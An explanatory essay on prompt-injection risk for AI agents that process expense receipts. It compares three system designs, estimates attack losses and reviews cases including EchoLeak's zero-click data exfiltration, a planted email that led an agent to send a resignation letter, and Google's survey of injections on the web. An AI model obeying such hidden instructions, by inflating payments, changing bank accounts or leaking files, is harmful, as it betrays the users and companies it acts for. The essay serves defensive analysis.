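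An attacker might also influence the model while it is writing the program. If the model reads a public web page for technical advice, a hidden instruction there could lead it to add a back door, which would remain until someone found it. *Agentic AI and Security* recommends doing web research in a separate session without access to the code, and having a person read the results before the model uses them.

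In a second design, a model reads each receipt and extracts the hotel, the dates and the amount. Conventional code checks that each field has the right format, applies the cap and pays the account on record. If an employee paid £90 for a room, a line hidden in the receipt could make the model return £150. The employee would gain £60, but they could do the same by editing the printed amount in the photo. The hidden line can't raise the payment above the cap or send it to someone else.

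A reviewer could catch the false amount if the software displayed it beside the photo of the receipt. Karpathy stresses the value of such displays, because people can check a picture faster than a page of text. The developer also has to avoid passing free text from the receipt to a later model, which could follow an instruction hidden in that text.

In the third design, the model decides whether to pay and makes the payment. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) shows why a company might want an agent with this much freedom. In its example, an employee asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. When the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may find that it lacks the policy and ask to fetch it from a shared drive. An agent that also made the payments could allow an exception when a conference had filled every cheaper hotel.

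An attacker could use a hidden line to invent a conference, ask for £1,500 or supply a different bank account. If the agent can also send email, the attacker might get it to forward files from the shared drive. David C advises developers to assume that an injection could do as much damage as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools.

| Design | What a hidden line on a receipt can change | What limits the loss |
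|---|---|---|
| A model writes the program once | Nothing, because no model reads the receipt | The program's rules, if the reviewer found the bugs |
| A model extracts the fields | The hotel, dates and amount | The cap and the account on record |
| A model decides and pays | The decision, the amount, the account and the use of other tools | The permissions on the agent's tools |

Anthropic says a developer could tell Claude to flag any expense over $100, or never to submit one without the user's confirmation. These rules limit an attacker far more reliably if the payment software enforces them. As the company adds enforced rules, the third design becomes more like the second. For routine hotel claims, the second design offers most of the convenience with little extra risk, and a person can handle the exceptions.

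### The expected cost of attacks

A company can make a first estimate of its losses by multiplying the number of attempts in a year (n), the share that succeed (p) and the average cost of a success (c):

expected loss = n × p × c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year against a company's software and 0.5% succeed, so the company should expect five successful attacks a year. The expected annual loss is £10,000 if each success costs £2,000, and £2.5 million if each costs £500,000. The model is equally resistant in both cases, but the company might accept the smaller loss in return for £60,000 of saved staff time, and should not accept the larger one.

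The company should compare this figure with what it already loses, since human clerks also pay some false claims. It should also consider how much a single loss would hurt, since a £500,000 theft that a large bank might easily survive could close a small firm.

The estimate is far too low if an attacker can reuse a successful text. The 0.5% is an average over many different attempts, most of which fail. An attacker who finds a text that works has no reason to try others. Suppose the first 199 attempts fail, the 200th succeeds, and the attacker sends the same text for the remaining 800. If it works 90% of the time, the company suffers 721 successful attacks and loses about £1.44 million at £2,000 each, more than 140 times the original estimate.

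The loss therefore depends heavily on how quickly the company notices the attack. If it blocks the text after ten repeats, nine of which succeed, the total loss is £20,000. David C recommends recording enough of what the system does to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output. He expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may give an early warning. Attempts could also increase once other criminals learn that an attack pays.

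Developers' test results are hard to use in the formula for similar reasons. Anthropic tested its browser agent with an attacker that could make 100 attempts in each test environment. With new safeguards, 1.4% of the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. This is a share of all attacks, so it doesn't show how many environments had at least one successful attack. Anthropic said a 1% success rate was still a meaningful risk.

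A company may do better to leave the model out of software where a successful attack would be catastrophic. David C advises that language models may be unsuitable for systems whose security can't tolerate the remaining risk. Anthropic took a similar approach in its 2025 browser trial. Its safeguards had cut the attack success rate from 23.6% to 11.2%, but it still blocked the agent from financial services websites and advised testers to avoid sites with sensitive legal or medical information.

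### EchoLeak and other evidence from actual use

Much of the evidence about prompt injection comes from demonstrations. In one OpenAI demonstration, a user asked the Atlas agent to write an out-of-office reply, and a planted email led it to send the user's boss a resignation letter. Outside researchers showed OpenAI an email that claimed ChatGPT had full authorisation to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time in tests with one particular user request. These demonstrations prove that a weakness existed, but they were carried out by researchers who had no intention of stealing anything.

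EchoLeak was an attack demonstrated on a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product that answers questions using a worker's emails and files. Willison (2025) explains that the attack extended a familiar technique, in which hidden instructions make a model find private data and put it into the address of a web link. When the user clicks the link, the data goes to the attacker's server. EchoLeak was a "zero-click" attack, meaning the victim didn't have to click anything.

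The security firm Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June. According to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10. That score doesn't measure actual damage, and Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that no customers were affected. The academic case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls it the first "real-world" attack of its kind. The phrase is fair for an attack on a working product, but readers could easily take it to mean that criminals had used it.

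Google researchers looked for attacks already planted on the web by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, for known injection patterns. According to Google, many matches were harmless because research papers and security articles quote injections to explain them. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers used Google's Gemini model and human reviewers to remove such cases. The remaining matches included pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, efforts to influence search results, helpful guidance for agents and some malicious attacks.

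Most of the injections Google found seemed to come from individual website owners who were experimenting or joking, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some pages told agents to delete all files on the user's machine, but Google thought these simple commands were unlikely to work. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google also found no significant amount of advanced attacks, such as those security researchers had published in 2025, according to a passage reproduced on the blog Shamelessly Plugged (2026).

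The 32% increase is hard to interpret without the starting number of malicious pages. A search for known patterns could also miss new ones, and the study left out social media. Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* that a website's contributors, as well as its owner, can plant instructions. Common Crawl also doesn't contain private emails or company documents, where an attack like EchoLeak would appear. Above all, the study behind the 32% figure counted pages containing injections and couldn't show whether any agent had obeyed one.

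People have tried prompt injection outside research, as the doctored court filings in Brazil and Connecticut show, although both attempts were discovered. Anthropic said in its March 2026 letter that it based its list of threats to agents on its own research and testing, not on observed incidents. Neither the filings nor the letter shows how much money or data attackers have taken through prompt injection.

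Victims may not always know they were attacked. An agent that follows a hidden instruction uses its own valid login, so a fraudulent payment can look like ordinary work in the company's records. Attacks could also have been uncommon so far because agents had access to little worth stealing, as Anthropic's remarks about phishing suggest. In that case, past losses would be a poor guide to the risk for a company about to give an agent access to its bank account.
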